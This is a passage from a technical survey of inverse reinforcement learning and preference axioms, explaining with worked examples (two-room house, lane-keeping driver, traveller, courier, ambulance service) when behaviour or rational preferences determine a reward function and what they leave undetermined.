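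This limit matters in practice because real behaviour usually varies. If a commuter takes the bus on 70 per cent of otherwise identical mornings and the train on the rest, an observer who assumes exact optimality can conclude only that she is indifferent between bus and train. To infer from the percentages that she somewhat prefers the bus, the observer has to change the behavioural model. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch assume entropy regularisation, in which the agent receives a bonus for keeping its choices random, and under this assumption they characterise all the rewards that lead to a given policy.

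### Agents that remember

Suppose an agent sits in a single room with two buttons, left and right, and alternates between them. This behaviour isn't strictly a policy, because a policy depends only on the current state, which here never changes. A Markov reward for this environment consists of two numbers, R(left) and R(right). If one is larger, the agent should press that button every time. If they are equal, any sequence of presses is optimal. So alternation is optimal only under these degenerate rewards, even though the reward may depend on the action and the agent doesn't randomise.

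Under a Markov reward, the future reward an agent can expect from a state generally does not depend on how it got there. So if an optimal agent takes different actions on different visits to the same state, those actions must be equally good.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) describes a case in which dependence on the past is more natural. An agent reaches a junction by one of two routes and then chooses between two exits. It prefers the north exit if it came by the coast and the south exit if it came over the hills. The classical axioms of rational preference allow this, and the agent must remember its route to choose the exit it prefers. A Markov reward gives the north exit the same value whichever way the agent came, so it cannot make this behaviour uniquely optimal.

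Including the relevant part of the past in the state solves this problem. The traveller's state then records the route, and the button-presser's records the last button, which gives two states, "last pressed left" and "last pressed right". Alternation becomes an ordinary policy with one action per state, and a reward of 1 for pressing the other button makes it uniquely optimal.

The enlarged environment has the same structure as the two-room house, with "press the same button" in place of "stay" and "press the other button" in place of "switch", so a state-only reward still fails for the reason given above. Such a reward works if the state records the last *two* presses, because the observer can then assign a reward of 1 to states in which the presses differ and 0 to states in which they match.

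Memory does nothing for an agent that tosses coins. The enlarged environment is still an MDP, so randomising is still at best tied.

Adding memory to the state also has drawbacks. Recording the last ten presses takes 1,024 states, where one was enough before. If the state contains the whole history, every rule that assigns one action to each possible history has its own indicator reward, however complicated the rule is. But no state then occurs twice in a single run, so any recorded sequence of actions fits some indicator reward and can't contradict an observer who claims that the agent is maximising one.

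### Kalman's inverse problem

Control engineers asked whether a given behaviour has a reward function decades before Russell named the IRL problem. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy, looked for "the criterion function or functions" that lead to it, and solved some simple cases. A year later Kalman asked which policies have such a function. Some policies could have none because he fixed a narrow class of functions in advance.

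He studied linear systems, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, and linear feedback laws, in which the control is a fixed multiple of the state. The cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, had to be quadratic, with one part penalising deviation of the state from zero and another penalising control effort. Engineers call the task of minimising such a cost the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) problem.

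A one-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane. At each step the driver steers by an amount u, and the new distance is x + u plus a random disturbance. The driver follows the law u = −kx, so with k = 0.5 she corrects half of the error at each step. Without the disturbance, x becomes (1 − k)x, which shrinks whenever k is between 0 and 2, so all of these laws keep the car in its lane. The question is which of them minimise the long-run average of qx² + ru² for some weights q ≥ 0 and r > 0.

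Palan, McCauley and colleagues (2020), in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, give a test that covers this case. In one dimension it reduces to finding a number p ≥ 0, where px² measures the future cost of being x away from the centre, such that

q = pk and rk = p(1 − k).

A solution always exists for k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5 and r = 1, for instance, p = 1 and q = 0.5, so a driver who corrects half the error each time is minimising 0.5x² + u². No solution exists for k of 1 or more, because rk is positive and cannot equal p(1 − k), which is zero or negative. No quadratic cost in the class therefore makes the laws with k from 1 up to 2 optimal, even though they are stabilising.

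A driver with k = 1.5, for example, overcorrects, so a metre to the left becomes half a metre to the right. A driver with k = 0.5 ends up half a metre to the left. The two cars are equally far from the centre on average, but the overcorrecting driver steers three times as hard, which makes the penalty for effort nine times as large. The gentler law is therefore better whatever weights the observer chooses. Full correction, k = 1, would be optimal only if there were no penalty for steering.

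Kalman's own condition applies to systems in continuous time with a single control input. In words, a stabilising feedback law is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when it doesn't amplify a disturbance of any frequency, compared with leaving the system alone. In symbols, for a controllable system dx/dt = Fx + gu with the law u = −kx, where x may now have several components and k is a row of coefficients, the condition is

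|1 + k(iωI − F)⁻¹g| ≥ 1 for every frequency ω.

Palan and colleagues describe a test for discrete time that works with any number of state variables and controls. It is a semidefinite feasibility problem, a kind of convex problem that standard software handles well. The software returns suitable weights if they exist, and if the problem has no solution, no quadratic cost in the class explains the control law. The weights may not be unique, even up to scale. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) give a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering the full set of weights uniquely over a finite time horizon.

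None of this contradicts the indicator construction. The overcorrecting driver follows a deterministic policy, so a reward that pays 1 for u = −1.5x and 0 for any other steering makes her uniquely optimal. There is even a quadratic cost that does it, namely

(u + 1.5x)² = u² + 3xu + 2.25x²,

which is zero when she follows her law and positive otherwise. It lies outside Kalman's class only because of the middle term, which multiplies the state by the control. If the observer admits that one extra term, every linear law is optimal for some quadratic cost and the test no longer excludes anything.

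Palan and colleagues tested this restriction by fitting linear laws to noisy demonstrations, with and without the requirement that the fitted law be optimal for some quadratic cost. On randomly generated systems with four state variables and two controls, ordinary fitting sometimes produced a law with infinite cost when demonstrations were few, and fitting under the requirement never did. The demonstrator's underlying law was optimal for a quadratic cost by design. *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies* (2021) warns that the same requirement can bias the result when the expert's law is not optimal. Both effects depend on the requirement ruling out some laws. Requiring the law to be optimal for *some* state-action reward would have neither effect, because every law meets that requirement.

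### Making the claim testable

If the reward may be any function of state and action, some reward explains any deterministic policy, so saying that one exists tells us nothing about the behaviour. Evidence can refute the claim once the observer considers only a smaller class of rewards. Economists make a similar restriction when they apply Afriat's theorem to a shopper's purchases, because they consider only utility functions under which more is better.

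The ten-room house gives a simple case. Suppose the observer proposes that the agent cares about two features only, being in the kitchen and walking, so that

R(s, a) = w₁ × (1 if s is the kitchen) + w₂ × (1 if a changes room),

where the weights w₁ and w₂ can be any numbers, positive or negative. The agent starts in the hall, goes to the study, then to the kitchen, and stays in the kitchen. These three choices are enough to refute the proposal:

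- Going from the hall to the study rather than the kitchen means that the kitchen is worth no more than an ordinary room. Going there rather than staying in the hall means that walking isn't unpleasant, because the hall and the study are equally good under this reward. So w₂ ≥ 0.
- Going from the study to the kitchen rather than to some other room means that the kitchen is worth no less than an ordinary room. With the previous step, all rooms are worth the same, so w₁ = 0.
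- Staying in the kitchen means that walking isn't pleasant either, so w₂ = 0.

Only the zero reward is left as an explanation, because an agent that wanted to be in the kitchen would have gone there directly, and one that liked walking would not have stopped.

If B is the kitchen, the same two features exclude none of the four policies in the two-room house. Always switching is uniquely optimal for an agent that likes walking (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1), and staying in both rooms is uniquely optimal for one that dislikes walking enough (w₁ = 1, w₂ = −10). The other two policies fit an agent that wants to be in B and one that wants to avoid it. How much a restriction excludes depends on the environment as well as the number of features, since two weights can match four policies but not ten billion.

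An observer can also restrict the reward by requiring the same function to explain behaviour in several environments. In Amin and Singh's version of the problem, each new environment adds inequalities, and a candidate reward must satisfy all of them. If the agent in the rewired house changes its button presses and still ends up in B, the indicator reward for its old policy no longer explains its behaviour, but R(A) = 0, R(B) = 1 does so in both houses.

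An observer can easily rescue a refuted proposal by adding features. In the ten-room house, adding a third weight for being in the study makes the recorded behaviour optimal again if the study and the kitchen give equal reward, the other rooms give less, and walking adds or subtracts nothing. The detour through the study is then as good as the direct route, so it is consistent with this reward but not predicted by it. If the observer keeps adding a feature each time the agent does something unexpected, the class of reward functions eventually allows a separate number for every state and action, and it can then fit every deterministic policy.

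## Which axioms on preferences guarantee a reward function?

One can start from an agent's behaviour and ask which rewards make it optimal, or start from the agent's preferences, including preferences between options it never gets to choose between. A reward function is harder to find in the second case. An indicator reward is enough to make any deterministic policy optimal, but a reward that represents preferences must also rank the alternatives the agent rejects, such as its third and fourth choices.

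The axioms concern preferences between lotteries over histories. A history is a finite record of what the agent observes and does, such as "A, switch; B, stay", and a lottery assigns probabilities to histories. In a given environment, every policy produces such a lottery, so an agent that can rank all lotteries can also rank all policies.

Much of the interest in these theorems comes from Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to find exactly which preferences make this true.

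### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem assumes four axioms, called the vNM axioms. A ≽ B means the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B means it strictly prefers A, and A ~ B means it is indifferent between them. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise.

- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. A diner who likes fish and pasta equally satisfies this axiom. A diner who has no view about how they compare does not.
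- **Transitivity.** If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A diner who likes fish at least as much as pasta, and pasta at least as much as soup, likes fish at least as much as soup.
- **Independence.** For any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. A diner who prefers fish to pasta also prefers a coin toss between fish and soup to a coin toss between pasta and soup. If the coin lands on soup, her choice makes no difference, and if it doesn't, she gets the dish she prefers.
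- **Continuity.** If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. If she ranks fish above pasta and pasta above soup, some chance of fish, with soup otherwise, is exactly as good as pasta for certain.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The function u is unique up to positive affine transformation, so only functions of the form a + bu, with constants a and b > 0, can replace it, just as Fahrenheit temperatures are 32 + 1.8 times Celsius temperatures.

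The standard proof constructs u from break-even points. Set u(fish) = 1 and u(soup) = 0. If the diner is indifferent between pasta and a 60 per cent chance of fish with soup otherwise, then u(pasta) = 0.6. The numbers 1 and 0 are arbitrary, but in every version of u the gap between soup and pasta is 1.5 times the gap between pasta and fish. Behaviour alone reveals much less. In the two-room house, an observer who knew the whole policy learned only that R(B) ≥ R(A).

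### A reward that depends on the whole history

A utility function scores complete histories, whereas a reward function scores steps. To get from one to the other, pay the agent at each step the amount by which its utility changes:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where t is a transition, meaning one observation and the action that follows it, and h·t is the history h with t added at the end. The sum of these payments over a history is its utility minus the utility of the empty history, because everything in between cancels. The vNM axioms therefore already guarantee a reward function.

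However, this reward may depend on everything that happened before. For example, the traveller's preferred exit depends on her route to the junction. Suppose her trips have utilities 10 (coast, north), 4 (coast, south), 3 (hills, north) and 8 (hills, south), and that reaching the junction is worth 0 by either route. Then the reward for the north exit is 10 if she came by the coast and 3 if she came over the hills. The number of separate rewards grows exponentially with the length of the history, and Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent may be unable to compute them. Guaranteeing a Markov reward, which has a single number for each transition, requires a further axiom.

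### Discount factors that vary

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether rational preferences must fit an MDP with one fixed discount factor. He ranked "prospects", each a starting state paired with a policy to follow from that state. He avoided ranking finished trajectories because a trajectory that narrowly missed a dangerous region doesn't show how the agent would have behaved there.

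Pitis assumed that preferences between prospects don't depend on the time or on earlier history, and added three axioms to the vNM four. The agent must be indifferent between policies that differ only in situations that can't arise. Its ranking of plans must be the same just before it takes an action and just after, which he calls dynamic consistency. And if it follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility must approach that of never switching as n grows. His theorem is that

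U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) Σ P(s' | s, a) U(s', Π),

where aΠ means taking action a and then following policy Π. This is the Bellman equation, except that the discount factor Γ depends on the state and the action.

The proof uses the uniqueness part of the vNM theorem. For a fixed state and action, dynamic consistency implies that the utility before the action and the expected utility after it rank all continuation policies in the same order. Both are expected utilities, so the first is a positive affine transformation of the second, with constant R(s, a) and multiplier Γ(s, a).

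Pitis shows with an example that the extra freedom is needed. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and it can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the low path forever has utility 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. Suppose that plans for getting down to the low path have the following utilities, which reproduce his numbers:

| Starting path | Go down at once | Wait one step, then go down | Stay forever |
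|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| High | 70 | 60 | 50 |

With γ fixed at 0.9, the reward for one step on the middle path must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so staying there forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. The reward for one step on the high path must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, so staying there forever is worth −30. Both values are wrong and in the wrong order. Changing γ can't fix the order, because for these utilities the middle path is always worth 10 more than the high one. Variable discounting fits every entry, with reward 0 and Γ = 0.875 for each step on the middle path, and reward 25 and Γ = 0.5 for each step on the high path.

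Γ can exceed 1 in places, as long as future rewards are still discounted in the long run. Meyer and Epstein had earlier derived similar equations with discount factors of at most 1, by assuming that every conceivable trajectory has a bounded utility, including one that repeats the same step forever. Pitis objects that a chess player need not evaluate an impossible game in which White plays e4 on every move.

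An observer who insists on a fixed γ can still get the optimal policy right. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, Pitis defines

R(s, a) = U∗(s, a) − γ Σ P(s' | s, a) U∗(s'),

where U∗(s) is the utility of behaving optimally from s, and U∗(s, a) is the utility of taking a first and behaving optimally afterwards. In the resulting MDP, the optimal policy and its values match the agent's own. This reward is a member of Metelli and colleagues' feasible set, with V(s) = U∗(s) and penalties U∗(s) − U∗(s, a). Behaviour leaves the values and the sizes of the penalties free, while complete preferences fix them. Pitis describes the difference from Ng and Russell in these terms: completely specified preferences give one reward, and partially specified preferences give a set. His reward is unique only after someone has chosen γ and the zero and unit of utility.

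The match covers optimal behaviour and single departures from it, but not the rest of the ranking. If a landslide destroyed the low path and the agent had to choose one of the other two permanently, it would prefer the high path, but maximising the fixed-γ reward would mean taking the middle one. This is a serious weakness because the main argument for recovering rewards instead of policies was that rewards transfer to a changed environment.

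### Forgetting the past

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh arrive at nearly the same equation with a single addition to the vNM axioms, by ranking finite trajectories. Their memorylessness axiom says that, for any past τ and any lotteries L and M that could follow it,

τ·L ≽ τ·M if and only if L ≽ M.

The traveller violates it, because her route reverses her ranking of the exits. Preferences satisfy the vNM axioms and memorylessness if and only if some utility function that represents them has the form

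u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t) u(τ), with m(t) > 0 and utility 0 for the empty trajectory.

Each transition therefore has a reward and a multiplier on everything that comes later. Ignoring the past doesn't guarantee an ordinary sum of rewards, because memorylessness only preserves the *order* of the continuations, and a transition can still increase or decrease the differences in utility between them.

To get a plain sum, u(t·τ) = r(t) + u(τ), Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity. It allows the past to change in one branch of a lottery while the other branches stay as they are:

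p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K if and only if p(τ₂·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(τ₂·M) + (1 − p)K.

The preference here depends on how the gap between L and M compares with the gap between N and K. If the preference is always the same for both pasts, the past does not change the size of the first gap, so every multiplier must be 1. The sum has no discount factor, but discounting is easy to add by giving the process a 1 − γ chance of ending after each step.

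Under their strongest axiom, path-obliviousness, preferences between trajectories depend only on the start and end states. If every state is reachable from some common starting state, the utility of a trajectory from s to s' is then φ(s') − φ(s), for some function φ of the state. The axiom suits chess or freestyle swimming, where only the result counts, but not diving or gymnastics, where judges score the performance. With γ = 1, this expression has the same form as the term that potential shaping adds to a reward. Here it can affect which trajectories are preferred, because trajectories can end in different states.

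The traveller's four trips show what each axiom excludes. In the last three rows of the table, the north exit is worth 10 from the junction and the south exit is worth 4.

| Axioms satisfied | Coast, north | Coast, south | Hills, north | Hills, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vNM only | 10 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| vNM and memorylessness | 12 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| vNM and additivity | 12 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| vNM and path-obliviousness | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |

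In the second row, the coast adds 2 points, and the hills tire her so much that she enjoys either exit half as much. She always prefers north, but the choice matters more after the coast. In the third row, the coast still adds 2 points, and the hills don't affect how much she enjoys the exits.

The two travellers differ in how they compare two lotteries. The first lottery gives an even chance of "coast, north" or "hills, south", and the second gives an even chance of "coast, south" or "hills, north". In both, each route and each exit has probability one half. The additive traveller is indifferent, since both lotteries average 8. The tired traveller prefers the first, which averages 7 for her against 5.5 for the second, because it gives her the better exit when she can enjoy it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that memorylessness, together with indifference between all such pairs of lotteries,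 can replace additivity.

### An exact condition for a Markov reward

Bowling and colleagues put discounting into the axiom itself. They don't assume that the environment is Markov, and their preferences concern histories whether or not any environment could produce them. Their axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each transition t such that, for all lotteries A and B,

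1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A.

In terms of utility this is easier to read:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

Putting t first multiplies the gap between any two continuations by the same factor, γ(t), so the gap stays the same if γ(t) = 1. For example, suppose t is an hour's wait with γ(t) = 1, and a fair coin decides between a wonderful evening out and a dull one. If one of the evenings has to begin with the wait, the agent must be indifferent about which one.

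Their theorem says that preferences satisfy the four vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount function γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h), with u(ε) = 0,

where ε is the empty history and u is a vNM utility function that represents the preferences. The reward is unique up to a positive scale factor.

The proof starts from the vNM theorem, which guarantees a utility function u. We can add a constant to make u(ε) = 0. Let r(t) = u(t), the utility of experiencing t and nothing else. Setting A = h and B = ε in the axiom, taking the utility of each side and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is the formula. Conversely, if the formula holds, u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) and u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B) both equal r(t). Setting them equal and rearranging gives the axiom.

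An observer can use the theorem to recover a reward from comparisons. Let h be a day at the seaside and t a scenic train ride, and set the scale by u(ε) = 0 and u(h) = 1. Suppose the agent is indifferent between the ride alone and a 20 per cent chance of the seaside day with nothing otherwise, so u(t) = 0.2. Suppose it is also indifferent between the seaside day for certain and a 10/11 chance of the ride followed by the seaside day, with nothing otherwise. Then 1 = (10/11) u(t·h), so u(t·h) = 1.1. Therefore

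r(t) = 0.2 and γ(t) = (1.1 − 0.2)/1 = 0.9.

Every further comparison involving the ride now tests whether a Markov reward fits the agent's preferences. If an evening at the theatre has utility 0.5, the ride followed by the theatre must have utility 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65. If the agent's answers imply 0.5 instead, no Markov reward on these transitions represents its preferences. The claim that a reward exists can therefore be refuted here, unlike the same claim about a deterministic policy when the reward may depend on both state and action.

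The preferences also determine what kind of sum the agent maximises. A constant γ(t) below 1 gives ordinary discounting, γ(t) = 1 everywhere gives a total or average reward, and γ(t) = 0 marks the end of an episode. Bowling and colleagues prove that γ(t) = 1 everywhere is equivalent to Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's additivity. They also state that memorylessness is equivalent to their own axiom when γ(t) may be any non-negative number, but the equivalence holds only if γ(t) is positive. If γ(t) = 0, the agent doesn't care what follows t, but memorylessness doesn't allow a transition to erase a preference.

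### Goals that break the axioms

In 2021, David Abel and colleagues looked for goals that no Markov reward can express. Bowling and colleagues tested their own conditions on two types of counterexample.

In the "steady-state" type, the goal concerns situations that never arise. Suppose the agent in the two-room house starts in B and the designer accepts only "go to B". The agent stays in B forever under both this policy and "stay in both", so the histories are identical and no reward gives "go to B" a higher value from B. An indicator reward does separate the policies if the designer also compares their values from A. Bowling and colleagues exclude this goal before any axiom applies, because they assume that preferences between policies depend only on the histories the policies produce. This assumption seems reasonable for goals about outcomes, but it excludes a designer who cares about the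 agent's dispositions for their own sake.

The "entailment" type is a more serious problem, because the goal concerns things that do happen. Suppose a canteen must serve fish at one meal and meat at the other, in either order. If a reward for each dish at each meal makes both menus optimal, the two dishes must bring equal reward at lunch, since otherwise replacing the worse lunch with the better one would improve one of the menus. The same holds at dinner, so serving fish twice is also optimal. The preferences violate temporal γ-indifference because meat is the better dinner after fish but the worse one after meat, and a non-negative γ(t) can shrink the gap between two dinners but not reverse it. Including the lunch dish in the state solves the problem.

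Some goals can't be expressed as a reward function even with extra memory. One example is a courier who maximises expected profit subject to a limit of 2 units of expected pollution, and who prefers any option within the limit to any option outside it.

| Option | Profit | Pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 3 |
| Main road | 8 | 2 |
| Bicycle | 0 | 0 |

She prefers the main road to the motorway because the motorway exceeds the pollution limit. If each is mixed with an even chance of the bicycle, the motorway mixture has expected pollution 1.5 and profit 5, and the main-road mixture has pollution 1 and profit 4, so she prefers the motorway mixture. This reversal violates independence. Her preferences also violate continuity. She ranks the main road above the bicycle and the bicycle above the motorway, so continuity requires some mixture of the main road and the motorway to be exactly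 as good as the bicycle. No such mixture exists, because any chance of the motorway takes the mixture over the limit and makes it worse than the bicycle, while with no chance of the motorway she has just the main road, which she prefers to the bicycle.

The violation means that her best choice can change after the plan is made. Suppose a coin toss each morning determines whether she gets the van or the bicycle. Before the toss, her best plan is to take the motorway if she gets the van. Once she has the van, the main road is best under the same objective. Bowling and colleagues argue that even someone who rejects independence should find it hard to accept such a reversal, in which the best way to continue depends on pasts that didn't happen.

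Penalising variance has similar effects. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a further 0 and 1. Suppose it maximises its mean total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2 with equal probability, which scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of what it received always gives a total of 1, which scores 1. The best choice therefore depends on the first reward. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to temporal γ-indifference and suggest including the earlier reward in the state.

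That is enough to reproduce the behaviour, but not the preferences, because the variance penalty also violates independence. The agent prefers a certain total of 2 to a certain 1. But if each is mixed with an even chance of a total of 1, the agent prefers the mixture that always gives 1, which scores 1 while the other scores 0.75. By the vNM theorem, no utility function represents these preferences in expectation, so no reward does, no matter how much history it includes.

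The entropy-regularised agents that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study also conflict with independence. Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that, under independence, an agent that picks actions with probabilities π(a | s) should value the choice at Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a). Entropy regularisation adds a bonus of H(π)/β, where β > 0 and H(π) = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s) measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. If two actions are each worth 10 and β = 1, choosing between them with equal probability is worth 10.69 to the agent, but letting an outside coin toss decide is worth only 10.

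Pitis's answer is to apply independence only to chance, meaning randomness in the environment, and to give the agent's own choices separate axioms. One is that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is available. Another is that an action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose without that action. Together with the requirement that better actions be more probable and that improving an option never lower the value of the choice, these yield

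π(a | s) proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)),

along with exactly the entropy bonus above, provided there are at least three actions. He interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose.

Pitis acknowledges that the axiom about lost value is a strong assumption and that much of the result depends on it. The interpretation also gives awkward results when actions are near-duplicates. In his example, a language model chooses among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of each other, and the paraphrases get 91 per cent of the probability. By the same formula, going from two distinct replies to these eleven raises the bonus from 0.69 to 2.40 when β = 1, although the nine extra paraphrases give the model hardly any more choice. Pitis suggests grouping similar actions and applying the odds axiom only within each group.

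### People who break the axioms

The most common objection to the vNM axioms is that people violate them. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented many violations, and Pitis cites a review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue that found "little empirical support" for discounted additive utility as a description of human behaviour. Bowling and colleagues mention a person who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but takes the $100 when the hundredth day comes. If she would also take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, adding a hundred-day wait to both options reverses her preference, and no discount function between 0 and 1 allows that reversal.

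Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goal is distinct from how they pursue it, since someone can want to save money and still spend it. Their theorem concerns only goals that one can express rationally. Pitis similarly attributes human violations of the axioms to bounded rationality, and says they don't count against the axioms as a standard.

This reply works for a designer, who can check her stated goals for contradictions and revise them. It is much less help to an observer doing IRL, who must infer the goal from behaviour alone. If the saver's spending doesn't express her goal, the observer needs some other account of how the two are related, and the axioms don't provide one.

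### Optimal policies without a reward

An agent can have an optimal policy even when no reward function represents its preferences. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, study tasks with a fixed number of steps, where both the environment and the policy may depend on the whole history. They call a policy optimal if, from every history that can occur, it does at least as well as any other policy.

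Completeness and transitivity alone don't guarantee such a policy. The courier satisfies both if she also ranks the options outside the limit, but before the toss she needs a plan that she will reject once she has the van. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that adding half of independence is enough. This half requires that if A ≽ B, mixing both with the same C does not reverse the order. Full independence also requires that mixing never turn a strict preference into indifference. Even without continuity, the weaker condition guarantees a deterministic optimal policy, which the agent can find by working backwards from the last step, much as with the Bellman equations.

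This allows preferences that have optimal policies but no reward function, even a history-dependent one. One of their examples is an agent that minimises the probability of some unacceptable event and cares about other things only if that probability is zero. Such an agent may prefer fish to pasta, but if both dinners come with a one per cent chance of the event, it is indifferent between them, so mixing in the risk erases the preference without reversing it.

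In another example, an ambulance service minimises expected deaths and considers cost only to break ties. Its preferences are complete, transitive and independent, but not continuous. It prefers a cheap rescue to an expensive one, and an expensive rescue to a death. It ranks a lottery between the cheap rescue and a death below the expensive rescue if there is any chance of death, and above it if there is none.

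An observer who watches the ambulance service will still find a reward that fits. A single finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest non-zero difference in expected deaths between them. Suppose that difference is 0.001 deaths, and costs never differ by more than £1 million. A reward that subtracts 2 billion for each death and 1 for each pound spent then has the same optimal policies as the service's own rule, because even the smallest difference in deaths changes the reward by 2 million, which is more than the largest difference in cost can.

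The reward can fail in a new environment. The service would spend £1 million to reduce expected deaths by one in a million, but an agent maximising the reward would not, because the reward for that reduction is equivalent to only £2,000.

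## What does behaviour leave unsaid about preferences?

The reward fitted to the ambulance service gets every choice in one environment right but misstates how much the service would spend to save a life. This can happen because an agent's choices reveal only a small part of its preferences. If an agent's complete preferences over lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms, they determine its utility function up to the choice of zero and unit. A policy shows only that the chosen option is at least as good as each of the others. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* notes that behaviour alone does not identify a reward function even up to a change of zero and unit.

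### Only the top of the ranking

A diner orders fish from a menu of five dishes. Assuming no ties, she could rank the dishes in 120 ways, and 24 of those rankings put fish first. In general, one choice among n options fits (n − 1)! strict rankings, which is 362,880 for ten dishes. A waiter could learn the rest of her ranking by telling her that the fish is unavailable, then that her second choice is too, and so on. An observer who watches an agent follow one policy in one unchanging environment can't learn the ranking this way, because the agent's favourite is always available.

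Policies are options too. On a 5 × 5 grid with four actions in each square, an agent has 4²⁵ deterministic policies, or about a quadrillion (10¹⁵). An observer who knows the agent's action in all 25 squares knows that its policy is at least as good as every other. That gives about a quadrillion comparisons, but every one of them includes the observed policy. If someone picks two policies at random, the chance that the observed one is among them is about two in a quadrillion.

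The observer knows a little more about the other pairs than this suggests, because most rankings of policies don't correspond to any reward function. A state-only reward on the grid consists of just 25 numbers, which determine the entire ranking. In the two-room house, knowing that a state-only reward has R(B) > R(A) is enough to determine the whole ranking, since every such reward becomes R(A) = 0, R(B) = 1 after a change of zero and unit.

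With three rooms in a row, gaps appear. Suppose again that the agent always goes right and that γ = 0.9. Up to an added constant, the state-only rewards that explain this are the combinations, with non-negative weights, of two extreme ones, which give rooms A, B and C the rewards (−1, 0, 0) and (−0.1, −1, 0). An agent that starts in A can follow four different courses, with these discounted totals:

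| Course from A | Total under (−1, 0, 0) | Total under (−0.1, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to C and stay | −1 | −1 |
| Go to C, then back and forth between C and B | −1 | −4.84 |
| Back and forth between A and B | −5.26 | −5.26 |
| Stay in A | −10 | −1 |

The second course beats the third in both columns, and so under every non-constant reward that explains the behaviour. The observer can therefore rank these two courses even though the agent follows neither. The observer cannot place "stay in A", which comes last under one reward and ties for first under the other. Three of the six strict rankings of the three rejected courses remain possible, because "stay in A" can fall above, between or below the other two.

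### How much better?

Even a full ranking of sure outcomes doesn't show how strong the preferences are. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give an example with three outcomes ranked x, y, z, where the ranking doesn't determine whether someone would choose y for certain or a fair coin toss between x and z. Suppose the diner ranks fish above pasta above soup. Utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do their squares, 1, 0.36 and 0. The coin toss between fish and soup is worth 0.5 in both cases, so she prefers the pasta under the first set of utilities and the toss under the second.

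Lotteries close this gap because they turn a statement about the sizes of two differences into an ordinary preference. Bowling and colleagues show how. Suppose A is better than B by α times as much as C is better than D:

u(A) − u(B) = α [u(C) − u(D)].

Moving the negative terms across and dividing by 1 + α gives

1/(1 + α) u(A) + α/(1 + α) u(D) = 1/(1 + α) u(B) + α/(1 + α) u(C),

which means that the agent is indifferent between two lotteries. Take A = pasta, B = soup, C = fish, D = pasta and α = 1.5. The left-hand lottery is then pasta for certain, and the right-hand one is a 60 per cent chance of fish with soup otherwise. This is the same break-even point that fixed pasta's utility at 0.6 in the vNM construction.

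In IRL, discounting can give an observer some of the information about the strength of preferences that lotteries would give. Nothing is random in the three rooms, yet the reward must satisfy R(A) ≤ 0.1 R(B) + 0.9 R(C). The same inequality would hold for an agent that liked a 10 per cent chance of B and a 90 per cent chance of C at least as much as A for certain, with probabilities in place of shares of discounted time. The observer gets this information only by assuming that the agent adds up rewards with a known discount factor. Asking the agent about lotteries can test that assumption.

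*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) treats IRL as one case of finding out whether a decision maker prefers some events to others and, if so, by how much. Its method is Bayesian, so when the behaviour does not show how strong a preference is, the answer depends on the prior over the agent's utilities and policies.

### Unrevealed and incomplete preferences

When the diner orders fish, the waiter doesn't learn whether she prefers pasta or soup. She may know which she prefers, but that preference is unrevealed. An agent's preferences are incomplete when it has no verdict on how two options compare. Both cases differ from indifference, where the agent judges the options equally good. As an example of incompleteness, Bowling and colleagues cite Ruth Chang's discussion of whether virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared.

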